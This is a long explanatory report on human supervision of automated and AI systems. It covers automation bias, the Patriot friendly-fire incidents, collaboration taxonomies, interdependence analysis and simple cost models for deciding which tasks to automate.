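Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. This could help more than hiring agents. In the example, five agents could keep up if each car requested help 0.3 times an hour instead of twice. But fewer requests also mean fewer human checks, so the company has to be confident that the cars will correctly handle the crossings that people no longer check.

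### How Cummings's predictions have held up

Waymo's low crash rate counts against Cummings's view that machine learning is too weak at reasoning to be trusted in safety-critical work without significant human oversight. Remote agents provide some oversight, which is why Reimer objects to calling the cars autonomous. But an agent who takes several seconds to answer can't stop a car from hitting a child who runs into the road. The car has to avoid such collisions by itself, and on city streets it usually does so better than a human driver.

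The record also counts against one of her more specific claims. In 2021 she wrote that, for the foreseeable future, machine learning would be unable to negotiate with other drivers or find even simple alternative plans. Five years later, robotaxis constantly do both in city traffic, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

Her warnings about rare situations have held up better. The car that tried to pass the Highway Patrol failed to act on a signal that most drivers would understand, even if they had never seen police hold back traffic. The construction-zone problem came back, which also fits her doubts about fixing failures one at a time. Waymo made changes after the incidents in May, but those changes evidently did not cover the closure in November.

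Cummings predicted that cars that rely on lane markings would fail in snow. This remains largely untested, because the five areas in Waymo's safety data (Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta) get little snow. There is little evidence even on rain, since only two of the 64 reportable crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened on wet roads.

Cummings's scheme of skills, rules, knowledge and expertise does not explain the stoppage during the power cut very well, because it rates how one person or machine reasons about one task. Crossing at a dark traffic light requires following a rule, and the cars did it thousands of times. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Cummings responded by calling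 for rules on how companies use remote operators. A regulator who tested one Waymo at a dark intersection would probably have passed it, but the test would not have shown what happens when hundreds of cars request remote help at the same time.

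## Whether a human supervisor makes up for brittleness

The usual remedy for a brittle system is a person who watches it and steps in when it goes wrong. Waymo's remote agents do this for cars, and airline dispatchers do it when they review a computer's route. Cummings and Bruni also argued for keeping people involved, because people can consider things nobody has quantified, and because a person who takes part in a decision stays more aware of the situation and responds better to surprises.

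But a supervisor can prevent a failure only by noticing the problem in time and choosing a better action than the machine did. Both are hard after months of watching the machine work correctly.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic account of the problem, based mainly on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Automation makes this harder in several ways:

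- **Skill.** An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who only watches may become a novice again. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.
- **Knowledge.** People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never gain the same knowledge.
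- **Awareness.** Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once gets no such time.
- **Attention.** Even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

An alarm can monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

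Bainbridge called it an "impossible task" for a person to check a computer's decisions as it makes them. Companies install such computers because they decide faster than people and weigh more factors, so a supervisor can't follow the computer's working and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Her claim holds only when checking a decision means repeating the whole calculation. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, a dispatcher can't calculate the shortest of a thousand routes but can easily see that the computer's choice runs between two storms.

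Her remedies depended on how much time there is to respond. If a process can stop safely, it should shut down automatically. If a failure develops over several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening. If it takes seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. To keep up their skills, operators could control the process by hand for part of each shift or practice on a simulator. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice.

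Bainbridge's paper is a short review with no experiment of her own, but later experience has often matched its claims. Kahn and colleagues report that after the crash of Air France flight 447, some critics worried that cockpit automation had eroded pilots' skills by leaving them so few difficult situations to handle. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

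Programmers who use AI now face a similar change. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift from producing work to evaluating it. In one study it reviews, people who used GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, failed to finish their tasks more often than people who used ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. Coding agents have since improved so much that this result is a poor guide to their speed today. But programmers may still share the complaint of one in another study, who could not see an error immediately and understood the generated code less well than code they would have written themselves.

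### Automation bias

Even a skilled supervisor who is paying attention may defer to the machine. Automation bias can lead to what Kahn and colleagues call errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong instruction. The pilots who accepted a computer's poor route between two storms came close to an error of commission, although several had considered other routes first.

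Knowing a system well doesn't necessarily protect people from this. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tried the company's Autopilot, which steers the car but requires the driver to stay alert. He wrote that he got so comfortable that he missed exits while busy with emails and calls. US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in ways Tesla could have foreseen.

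Automation bias can also occur without boredom or time pressure. In Britain, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. Kahn and colleagues point out that officials kept trusting the software despite substantial evidence against it, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

People may defer to advice in general, though, not just to machines. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human colleague. Under both labels, physicians who received inaccurate advice did about 40% worse than those who received accurate advice. That gap includes the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice, so bad advice may account for only part of it.

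Omissions are even harder for a supervisor to catch, because a doctor who reads only the AI's report sees no wrong statement to correct. Shin wrote 64 radiology cases that each described a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung that was putting pressure on the heart. When told to report everything important, the four models tested mentioned the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the emergency in only 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. Newer models may do better, and one leading model in Shin's wider tests largely avoided the problem.

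Human experts are prone to the same mistake. In an earlier experiment that Shin describes, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had added to it. An AI can also be the second reader. In a test of 24 cases, a separate AI critic with open-ended instructions restored every finding the first model had left out.

### How HACT divides the work

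"A person supervises the system" can describe very different arrangements. Cummings and Bruni's chapter proposed the human-automation collaboration taxonomy, or HACT, to tell them apart. It divides a decision into three roles:

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Moderator | Keeps the process moving, for example by starting it or setting a time limit |
| Generator | Analyzes the data and works out possible solutions |
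| Decider | Chooses the final solution and can veto it |

Each role gets a rating from 2 (a person does it alone) to −2 (automation does it alone), with 0 for an equal share. Suppose an operator plans a route by choosing every point along it, while a program checks the fuel and warns about restricted areas. Cummings and Bruni rate this (2, 1, 2), because the person sets the pace, does most of the planning and makes the decision.

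They rate the Patriot missile-defence system at (−2, −2, 1) because the computer sets the pace and produces the only solution, and all the operator can do is veto it within 15 seconds. The system is at level 6 on the ten-step scale, which reflects the veto but not how little the operator contributes before it.

The ratings describe a system but don't predict how well it will work, as Cummings and Bruni acknowledge. They also leave out how clearly the machine shows what it is doing and why, and whether the person has the right information, which mattered a great deal in the Patriot's case.

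### The Patriot in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Cummings and Bruni blamed the short time operators had to veto an attack, because they could not tell within 15 seconds that the targets were friendly aircraft. Other accounts suggest that more time might not have been enough.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years as an Army specialist in air-defense systems. The Patriot has two modes. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it, which matches the rating of (−2, −2, 1). In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator approves. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The decider's rating would then be 2, the change Cummings and Bruni recommended for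 the Patriot. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the crew that hit the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide, not 15.

The crews could veto the software's decisions but had little reason to do so. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the Army had trained them to trust the software. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and poor communication links left some batteries almost on their own. Giving crews more time to veto a decision doesn't help much if they get no better information in that time.

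The loss of the F-18 is even stronger evidence against relying on a human check. After the Tornado incident, commanders had crews keep the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone readied them. Then radar interference produced a false missile on the display. The officer in charge ordered the crews to ready the launchers, intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The added safeguard had created an automation surprise, because an order to ready the launchers was also an order to fire when the batteries were in automatic mode.

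The Patriot's automatic mode was also clearly brittle. Its logic came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked much lower, where it was far easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley's early studies found the logic too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. After the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on that mode.

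A general later asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". This is hard partly because the system very rarely mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and the Patriots shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 missions. The batteries also fired at nine real missiles and probably stopped them all. Yet two of the system's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

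The 18% is the more useful figure for an operator deciding whether to fire. Operators had no reason to expect it, because their training stressed trust in the software. But a crew that vetoed every launch would have spared two aircraft and let nine missiles through. To do better, the crew needed a way to tell aircraft from missiles.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The Navy already gave operators more control of Aegis, a similar system for ships, but this did not prevent a much worse mistake in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported it as a military aircraft that was descending.

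### The missile-planning experiment

Cummings and Bruni also used HACT to analyze an experiment in which 20 US Navy personnel matched Tomahawk missiles on ships and submarines to planned missions. They compared three interfaces. In all three, the person set the pace and made the final decision, so only the generator's rating differed.

| Interface | How the operator found a match | HACT rating |
|---|---|---|
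| 1 | By hand from tables, with sorting and warnings about mismatches | (2, 1, 2) |
| 2 | From the same tables, by hand or with a computer search whose criteria the operator chose and ranked | (2, 0, 2) |
| 3 | From a graphical display, with a computer search that allowed only a few criteria | (2, −1, 2) |

Operators did worse with the third interface than with the first (p = 0.011) or the second (p = 0.031). The first two did not clearly differ (p = 0.119). Cummings and Bruni concluded that performance dropped because the computer led the search for solutions.

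The design can't establish this, because the third interface also replaced the tables with graphics and hid the raw data. Operators may have struggled because they could not see a missile's details, regardless of who was leading the search. Cummings and Bruni say that trust and visual design probably affected the results. To separate the causes, they would have needed a fourth interface with the original tables and the more limited search.

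The statistical evidence is also modest. With three comparisons, a common correction lowers the threshold for each p-value from 0.05 to about 0.017. If the published values don't already include such a correction, only the difference between the first and third interfaces falls below that threshold. One of the first two interfaces may still be better than the other, despite the p-value of 0.119, because 20 people may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

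The fuller account, in Cummings and Bruni's *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems* (2010), is more cautious. They found no clearly dominant scheme across a number of measures and advised designers to weigh mission performance against other goals, such as a lower workload. The two accounts are compatible, because an interface can produce worse matches and still have other advantages.

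Neither result shows whether a person can make up for a planner's brittleness. Testing this would have required cases that the search algorithm handled badly and a comparison with the computer working alone.

### Coaching a team of unmanned vehicles

In 2012 Cummings, How and colleagues compared a planner with and without human guidance in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. They reported that people improved the planner's results by up to 50%.

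Each participant supervised a team of four simulated vehicles: a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an armed drone and an unmanned boat. The team had to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones. The vehicles divided the work by auction, with each task going to the highest bidder. They also planned their own search paths, but only four points ahead, because the calculation required grows exponentially with path length. A person could make up for this by sending a vehicle to a distant area that the team had neglected.

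Participants completed three ten-minute sessions. The software prompted them to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session. For comparison, one operator ran 27 sessions and accepted every plan without adding anything, which was close to running the planner without a human.

| Measure | Effect of human guidance |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every interval |
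| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no clear gain at 120 seconds |
| Keeping track of targets | No measurable gain |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No gain (p = 0.974) |

This division makes sense because people had useful hunches about where and when to look, but could add little to the rapid calculations needed to follow several moving targets at once.

The 50% gain is more than an average operator would achieve, because Cummings and colleagues counted only the nine of 31 participants who reviewed new plans when the software prompted them, and these nine had also performed better than the rest. They usually accepted the computer's plan and changed it about 30% of the time. If these nine improved the result by 50% and the other 22 made no difference, the average gain would be about 15%.

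Some of the 22 may have made performance worse. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that operators who ignored the prompts and forced rapid changes of plan increased their own workload and made the vehicles less effective. Participants with military experience, whom an armed force would most naturally choose as supervisors, tended to have negative attitudes toward unmanned vehicles, and none of them were among the nine who worked best with the planner.

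Part of the gain in area searched may also have come from the timing of the prompts. The unaided planner searched more when it replanned less often, probably because the vehicles had more spare time to search between plans. When it replanned every 120 seconds, it covered as much ground as the people did, so engineers might have achieved some of the same improvement by lengthening the interval between plans.

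Cummings and colleagues called such planners brittle, but they tested this one under the conditions it was built for. The vehicles could not be destroyed, and the planner's designers already knew that its short horizon was a limitation. The study is good evidence that people and planners can have complementary strengths, but weaker evidence that a person can make up for a planner's brittleness when something unforeseen happens.

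### When supervision improves the result

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a larger review that pooled 18 experiments, also found that supervision has mixed effects. More automation usually improved routine performance, but supervisors were less aware of the situation and did worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analyzing information to selecting actions.

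Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better together than either did alone if the person was better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone if the AI was better. AI has improved greatly since those experiments, so it is probably now better than the person at many more tasks.

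A simple calculation shows why a better machine is harder to supervise. Suppose that a machine is right in a fraction *a* of cases. The supervisor corrects a fraction *c* of its errors, but also replaces a fraction *f* of its right answers with wrong ones. The supervisor changes the overall accuracy by

(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *f*

Take an invented supervisor who corrects half of the errors and spoils 5% of the right answers:

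| Machine alone | Machine with supervisor |
|---|---|
| 80% | 86% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 95% | about 92.8% |
| 99% | about 94.6% |

The supervisor is equally skilled in every row, but a better machine leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Automation bias lowers *c*, because a supervisor who trusts the machine too much accepts its errors. A supervisor who accepts everything adds nothing, since *c* and *f* are then both zero. Distrust instead raises *f*, as it may have done among the operators who kept forcing new plans on the vehicles.

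The calculation changes for a brittle machine because its accuracy depends on the conditions. The invented System A was right in 99.5% of cases inside its operating envelope and 20% of cases outside it. The same supervisor would lower accuracy inside the envelope to about 94.8% and raise accuracy outside it to 59%. Having the supervisor review every case would therefore improve overall accuracy only if more than about 11% of cases fell outside the envelope.

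A supervisor who knew when to step in would do much better. With 5% of cases outside the envelope, System A alone is right about 95.5% of the time. Accuracy would fall to about 93% if the supervisor reviewed every case, but rise to about 97.5% if they reviewed only the cases outside the envelope. The benefit of supervision therefore depends heavily on recognizing those cases, which a brittle system often fails to signal.

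Some errors do far more harm than others, so a supervisor who spoils many routine answers may still be worthwhile if they prevent one fatal mistake. A supervisor who can stop the process safely also doesn't need to know the right answer, only that something is wrong.

An organization can measure *c* and *f* instead of assuming that its supervisors are effective. It could give them cases with known answers, including some that the machine gets wrong, and count how many errors they correct and how many right answers they spoil. Bainbridge warned against making a working system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A simulator avoids this problem, but people who know they are being tested may be more alert than in the sixth hour of an uneventful shift.

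## Deciding which parts of a complex task to give to AI

An organization can avoid some of the trouble with supervision by choosing carefully which parts of a task to automate. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) list how to make this choice among the questions that decades of automation research have only partly answered. They think AI extends the old problems without making that research obsolete. For example, a neural network that controls the heating may make it harder for people to predict when the heat will come on, but earlier controllers caused the same difficulty.

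### Scoring a task with 18 questions

Irons and colleagues wanted a method that a small team could use without a human-factors specialist. In their method, an analyst answers 18 questions about a task. Eight concern the task, including how much the world changes during it, how much its parts depend on one another, and whether it requires knowledge that is hard to write down. Six concern the workers and the risks, and four concern what the organization needs, such as handling far more cases.

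An answer scores 0 points if it favors automation, 2 if it favors keeping a person involved, and 4 if it favors collaboration, in which a person and an AI work back and forth toward a solution. The analyst multiplies each score by a weight from 1 to 3 and adds up the results. A low total points to automation and a high one to collaboration. A total in between points to augmentation, in which the AI advises and the person decides.

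The questions on change and interdependence rest partly on Cummings and Bruni's claim about brittleness. Automation is better suited to a static world, and the case for keeping a person involved grows as the world becomes less predictable. Strong interdependence gets the full 4 points because it may be impractical to separate out pieces for automation when each piece affects the others.

Irons and colleagues tried the method on nine scientific tasks, using information from 24 specialists. Photographing specimens in a biological collection had the lowest total. Choosing follow-up conditions for growing protein crystals tied for the highest. Biologists need good crystals to find a protein's structure with X-rays, but they can't predict which conditions will produce them. When a first attempt gives promising but poor crystals, they have to decide what to try next.

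| | Photographing specimens | Choosing follow-up crystal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change during the task | Low | Medium to high |
| Interdependence of its parts | Medium | Medium to high |
| Variation between cases | Low | Medium to high |
| Uncertainty about cause and effect | Low | High |
| Knowledge that is hard to write down | No | Yes |
| High stakes | Yes | No |
| Need for much greater scale | Yes | No |
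| Total score | 16 | 35 |
| Recommendation | Automation | Collaboration |

The recommendations are sensible. The exact totals deserve less trust, because the published answers and weights don't add up to them.

The weights are also a matter of judgment. Irons and colleagues adjusted the weights in discussion after scoring one of the tasks, and they looked at the total scores before grouping them into three clusters. Pairs of researchers gave opposite answers about 20% of the time and differed by a smaller amount another 15% of the time. Nobody has yet shown that teams that follow the recommendations do better work.

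Adding up the scores can hide a serious objection among minor ones. Photographing specimens is rated high-stakes, the factor with the greatest weight, yet it still comes out as the best candidate for automation. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that some factors may have to override the rest, and for those a veto would work better than points. Using a single total also implies that more automation means less human control. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that a system can have a lot of both, like a camera that runs by itself but lets a curator stop it and retake any picture.

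The analyst scores each task alone, which is a more serious problem for complex work. For example, one person photographs a specimen, another types the details from its label into a database, and a curator checks them. A blurred photograph can lead to a wrong date two steps later. The question about interdependence covers the parts within a task, so the analyst can easily miss errors that pass from one task to another.

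The method also doesn't measure how capable the AI is. Irons and colleagues left this out deliberately so that teams could use the questions early in a project, but as a result, a task gets the same score whether the AI is from 2024 or 2026. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) uses a scale that can change with the technology. It runs from H1, where an AI agent handles the task entirely on its own, to H5, where the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

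The AI's capability matters because a human partner can become a disadvantage as the AI improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives this mathematically from a common mistake, which is counting shared evidence twice. If a doctor and a program read the same scan and agree, for example, the doctor may treat this as two independent opinions. When people make this mistake, there is a level of capability above which the AI does better alone than a person does with its help. That level is the person's own ability when the two have nearly the same information, and higher by some margin when their information differs. Showing people which part of the AI's advice is new to them would raise the level, so collaboration would remain useful with more capable AI.

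### Why a machine does not simply replace a person

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They therefore reject the assumption, built into scoring methods, that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work as it was. Their title refers to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", like the one Fitts and colleagues drew up. They argue that such lists can't improve coordination between people and machines, and propose a different question: "How do we make them get along together?"

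Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) explain part of the reason in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*. Automating a subtask also creates new dependencies between it and the rest of the work. Suppose a controller used to phone each airport to ask whether it could take a diverted aircraft, and sometimes learned during the call that fuel was running low. If a program now requests the places electronically, the requests go out faster, but nobody hears about the fuel, because that was a useful side effect of the call that no list of tasks mentioned.

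A fixed division of work can also become outdated during the task. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) points out that whether a person or a machine is better at a job depends on the circumstances, which nobody can fully predict. Field studies of hospitals, emergency services and military units have found that people take over one another's roles as needed. The paper therefore recommends letting work move between people and machines, or having both do the same work at once.

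These objections are good reasons to look beyond individual tasks, but somebody still has to decide whether the program or the controller will assign the aircraft. Relative ability is an obvious place to start. Automation also changes some jobs much more than others. A spreadsheet that adds up a column of figures probably removes few useful side effects of doing the work by hand, while a program that replaces a phone call may remove several.

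### Mapping who needs what from whom

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a practical way to find such dependencies, called interdependence analysis. A designer lists the subtasks and what each one requires, then rates how well each person or machine could do each subtask and how much the others could help. A dependency is hard if the job can't be done without help, as when a robot has to lift something too heavy for it. It is soft if help only makes the work faster or more reliable, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues think that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependencies.

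The designer then works out what each dependency requires. To help a robot decide whether it can drive over an obstacle, a person has to see the obstacle (observability), know that the robot will ask before it continues (predictability), and be able to change what it does (directability).

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest for simulated rescue robots. In one task, a humanoid robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve, while its operator worked remotely with a delay of at least half a second. The team first tried to automate the grasping and lifting by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This failed repeatedly. The robot couldn't reliably position its hand or check its own grip, and the automatic replay left the operator no chance to check it either.

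The team changed the replay to run one step at a time and show each movement in advance. The operator could then see a mistake coming but had to abandon the whole script to correct it, so the final version let the operator change, repeat or skip any step. The team used 50 of these scripts in five contest runs, with an average of nine pauses and seven corrections per run. Eight scripts failed, but the operator recovered each time. Each run used about ten scripts. If each script had an independent 84% chance of working and nobody could recover from a failure, only about 17% of runs would have completed every script.

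The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This is weak evidence for the method, because the teams also differed in their software and operators. Johnson and colleagues also admit that a creative designer could have thought of the same features without the method. The change to the scripts is more convincing because it involved the same robot and the same job, although Johnson and colleagues don't report how often the fully automatic version failed.

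### The airport closure as a map of dependencies

The airport closure from the start of the report shows what the analysis adds. Several aircraft need new destinations, and a planning program could do much of the work. The ratings in this table are illustrative:

| Subtask | How well the program can do it alone | Who can help | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the airports each aircraft can reach | Well, if its fuel figures are current | Crews | The program shows how old each figure is, and crews can correct it |
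| Find out what each airport can handle | Partly; it knows the runways but not about a broken fuel truck | Airport staff | Staff can report a shortage, and the program shows which airports have not confirmed |
| Assign the aircraft | Very well, if the facts are right | The controller | The program shows what the plan assumes, and the controller can fix one destination and rerun it |
| Redirect the aircraft | Not at all, if only a controller may give the order | The controller and crews | The program warns the controller before it changes a plan that crews are already following |

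Aircraft assignments must fit what the airports can handle, and the program can't get that information without help. Scoring the assignment task alone might miss this dependency and make the task look ideal for automation. Automating it makes the airport staff's reports more important, so designers with a limited budget may gain more from improving those reports than from improving the algorithm.

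Other dependencies are soft. A captain might mention that a passenger is ill, which makes an airport near a hospital more attractive. The program can work without such messages, but the plan will be better if the captain can send them quickly and the controller can use them.

The table leaves out time. If an airport takes eight minutes to confirm its fuel supply and an aircraft has to choose a destination within five, the confirmation comes too late. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) criticizes earlier methods, including Johnson's, for this omission and introduces software that simulates how people and robots coordinate over time. In the airport case, even writing the expected delay next to each dependency would improve the table.

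More dependencies appear once the aircraft have landed, because aircraft, crews and passengers are then in the wrong places. *Airline Disruption Management*, a review of planning methods, describes how an airline's control center has to reassign all of them. *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (2025) reports that these centers often make the decisions one after another, with too little coordination. *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (2025) gives an example of how this can fail. Switching to another type of aircraft may seem to rescue a flight, but the crew may not be licensed to fly it. The paper's algorithm plans aircraft and crews together in close to real time, whereas many earlier methods took up to 15 or 20 minutes.

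Even planning software with a faster algorithm needs accurate, current records. Southwest Airlines canceled 16,700 flights around Christmas 2022, according to CBS News' *Southwest Airlines executive apologizes for December meltdown*. Its crew-scheduling software kept running during the winter storm, but changes came faster than staff could process them. Without up-to-date crew assignments, the software couldn't find crews for the flights that needed them. The pilots' union, SWAPA, also blamed poor preparation and leadership, and said it had been warning the airline about its crew-scheduling technology since 2014.

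### A simple cost test

Interdependence analysis helps designers decide how to automate a subtask, but not whether it is worth the money. A simple test, offered only as an illustration, is to automate if the labor saved per case is worth more than the expected loss from errors:

*L* × (1 − *c*) × [(1 − *q*) × *e*₁ + *q* × *e*₂]

Here *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches, *c* is the share of errors that someone catches in time, and *q* is the share of cases outside the system's operating envelope. The system's error rate is *e*₁ inside the envelope and *e*₂ outside it.

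The invented System A is wrong in 0.5% of cases inside its envelope and 80% of cases outside it. In this example, people catch half of its errors, each uncaught error costs $500, and automation saves $10 of labor per case.

| Situation | Expected loss per case | Worth automating? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of cases outside the envelope | $5.23 | Yes |
| 5% of cases outside the envelope | $11.19 | No |
| 2% outside, and each error also spoils two dependent subtasks | $15.68 | No |

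In the last row, an uncaught error costs $1,500 instead of $500 because it ruins three pieces of work. Automation stops saving money when about 4.4% of cases fall outside the envelope if the subtask stands alone, but at only about 1% if two other subtasks depend on it. Changing conditions raise *q*, interdependence raises *L*, and the loss depends on their product, so a system that saves money on a routine, separate job can be a bad choice for a changing, connected one.

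The test underestimates the value of automation because it leaves out the mistakes made by the people who do the job now. If their errors cost an average of $2.50 per case, replacing them saves a total of $12.50 per case, and automation pays even with 5% of cases outside the envelope. The test overestimates the value of automation if the $10 doesn't already account for the price of the AI and the time people spend checking its work.

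All of the quantities except the labor saving are hard to estimate. *q* depends on future conditions, and last year's records may come from an unusually quiet year. *e*₂ is hard to measure in ordinary service because it concerns rare cases. Automation bias can lower the share of errors caught as people come to trust the system, so a trial in the first month may overestimate *c*.

The cost of an error may be the hardest to estimate because it includes damage to other people's work. It can also rise faster than the number of errors. If the same wrong assumption misdirects ten aircraft at once, they may fill every alternate airport and cost far more than ten times as much as one misdirected aircraft. An average can also hide a small chance of catastrophe, so an average saving of $10 shouldn't settle the matter if an error could kill someone.

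Even a rough calculation shows which estimate matters most. With 5% of cases outside the envelope, System A becomes worthwhile if people catch about 55% of its errors instead of 50%. A company in that position should measure how many errors its staff catch before paying for a more accurate system.

### Measures that make automation safer

The most direct way to estimate *e*₂ is to deliberately test the system outside its envelope. For the airport planner, this could mean outdated fuel figures, a runway that closes halfway through, or an airport that reports free places it doesn't have. Fifty independent cases outside the envelope are enough to estimate an error rate of 80% to within about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to recognize a collapse. Measuring an error rate of 0.5% inside the envelope takes far more cases, since even 2,000 would produce only about ten errors.

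*SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing work with generative AI, allows full automation only if the AI passes a test of this kind on tasks it hasn't seen before and under changing conditions. People must also be able to trace its inputs and edits, veto its decisions and undo the change to automation. In ToolMaze, GPT-5.5 handled announced faults much better than silent ones, which is a good reason to include faults that produce no error message. But testers can only try conditions they have thought of, so they still face the designers' problem of foreseeing what will matter.

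Slack and checks between subtasks reduce the damage from errors that get through. In the cost example, a check that stops System A's error before it reaches the two dependent subtasks brings the cost of that error back down from $1,500 to $500. With 2% of cases outside the envelope, automation then saves money as long as the check costs less than $4.77 per case. The robot team's pauses served as checks because they let the operator inspect the grip before the robot lifted the hose. Slack gives people time to act on what a check finds. A controller who keeps one place free at a nearby airport can use it for an aircraft that the program sent to the wrong airport.

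A system can also help by reporting when it has reached its limits. Johnson and colleagues' display showed the operator a virtual arm that turned from green to red if the robot couldn't reach the chosen position, so the operator knew before giving the command. Suppose 5% of System A's cases are outside the envelope, and the system detects four out of five of them and passes them to a person. If we ignore false alarms and the person's mistakes, the expected loss falls from $11.19 to $3.19 per case, while the average saving falls only from $10 to $9.60, so automation now saves more than it loses.

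Research described in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) supports this division. The best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the AI's predictions added little, partly because they made less effort when the prediction looked confident. Confident errors are therefore especially dangerous, because people check them least. Testers should compare the system's confidence with its accuracy outside the envelope as well as on ordinary cases.

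People who receive the difficult cases have to be able to handle them, so it makes sense to rehearse handovers. In the robot contest, the operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands, but in three of the five runs the task would have failed without the older method of controlling each joint separately. An operator who had practiced only with the virtual arm would have struggled in those runs. Irons and colleagues are considering a new question about how people deal with errors, because skills and awareness matter much more when someone has to take over quickly.

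A realistic rehearsal should have people take over from the automation while also managing the dependencies between tasks. The controllers could practice with the planning program switched off, several aircraft low on fuel and two airports slow to answer. The evidence for rehearsal is less direct than the evidence for checks, because it comes mainly from what goes wrong when people lose practice. Organizations should therefore time their own exercises and record whether people chose a safe plan, rather than assume that an annual drill is enough.

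These decisions need review as models improve. Suppose a new version of System A is wrong in 20% of cases outside its envelope instead of 80%. If 5% of cases fall outside the envelope, its expected loss drops from $11.19 to $3.69, and a stand-alone subtask that wasn't worth automating becomes worth automating. If two other subtasks depend on it, the loss is still $11.06, so a person should keep doing it unless the organization also adds a check.

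A new model can also fail where the old one didn't, so the team has to repeat the tests outside the envelope even if the average score has gone up. The team should also update *q*, because people tend to give a better system harder work. For example, if the planner does well with five diverted aircraft, someone will soon want to use it for fifty.
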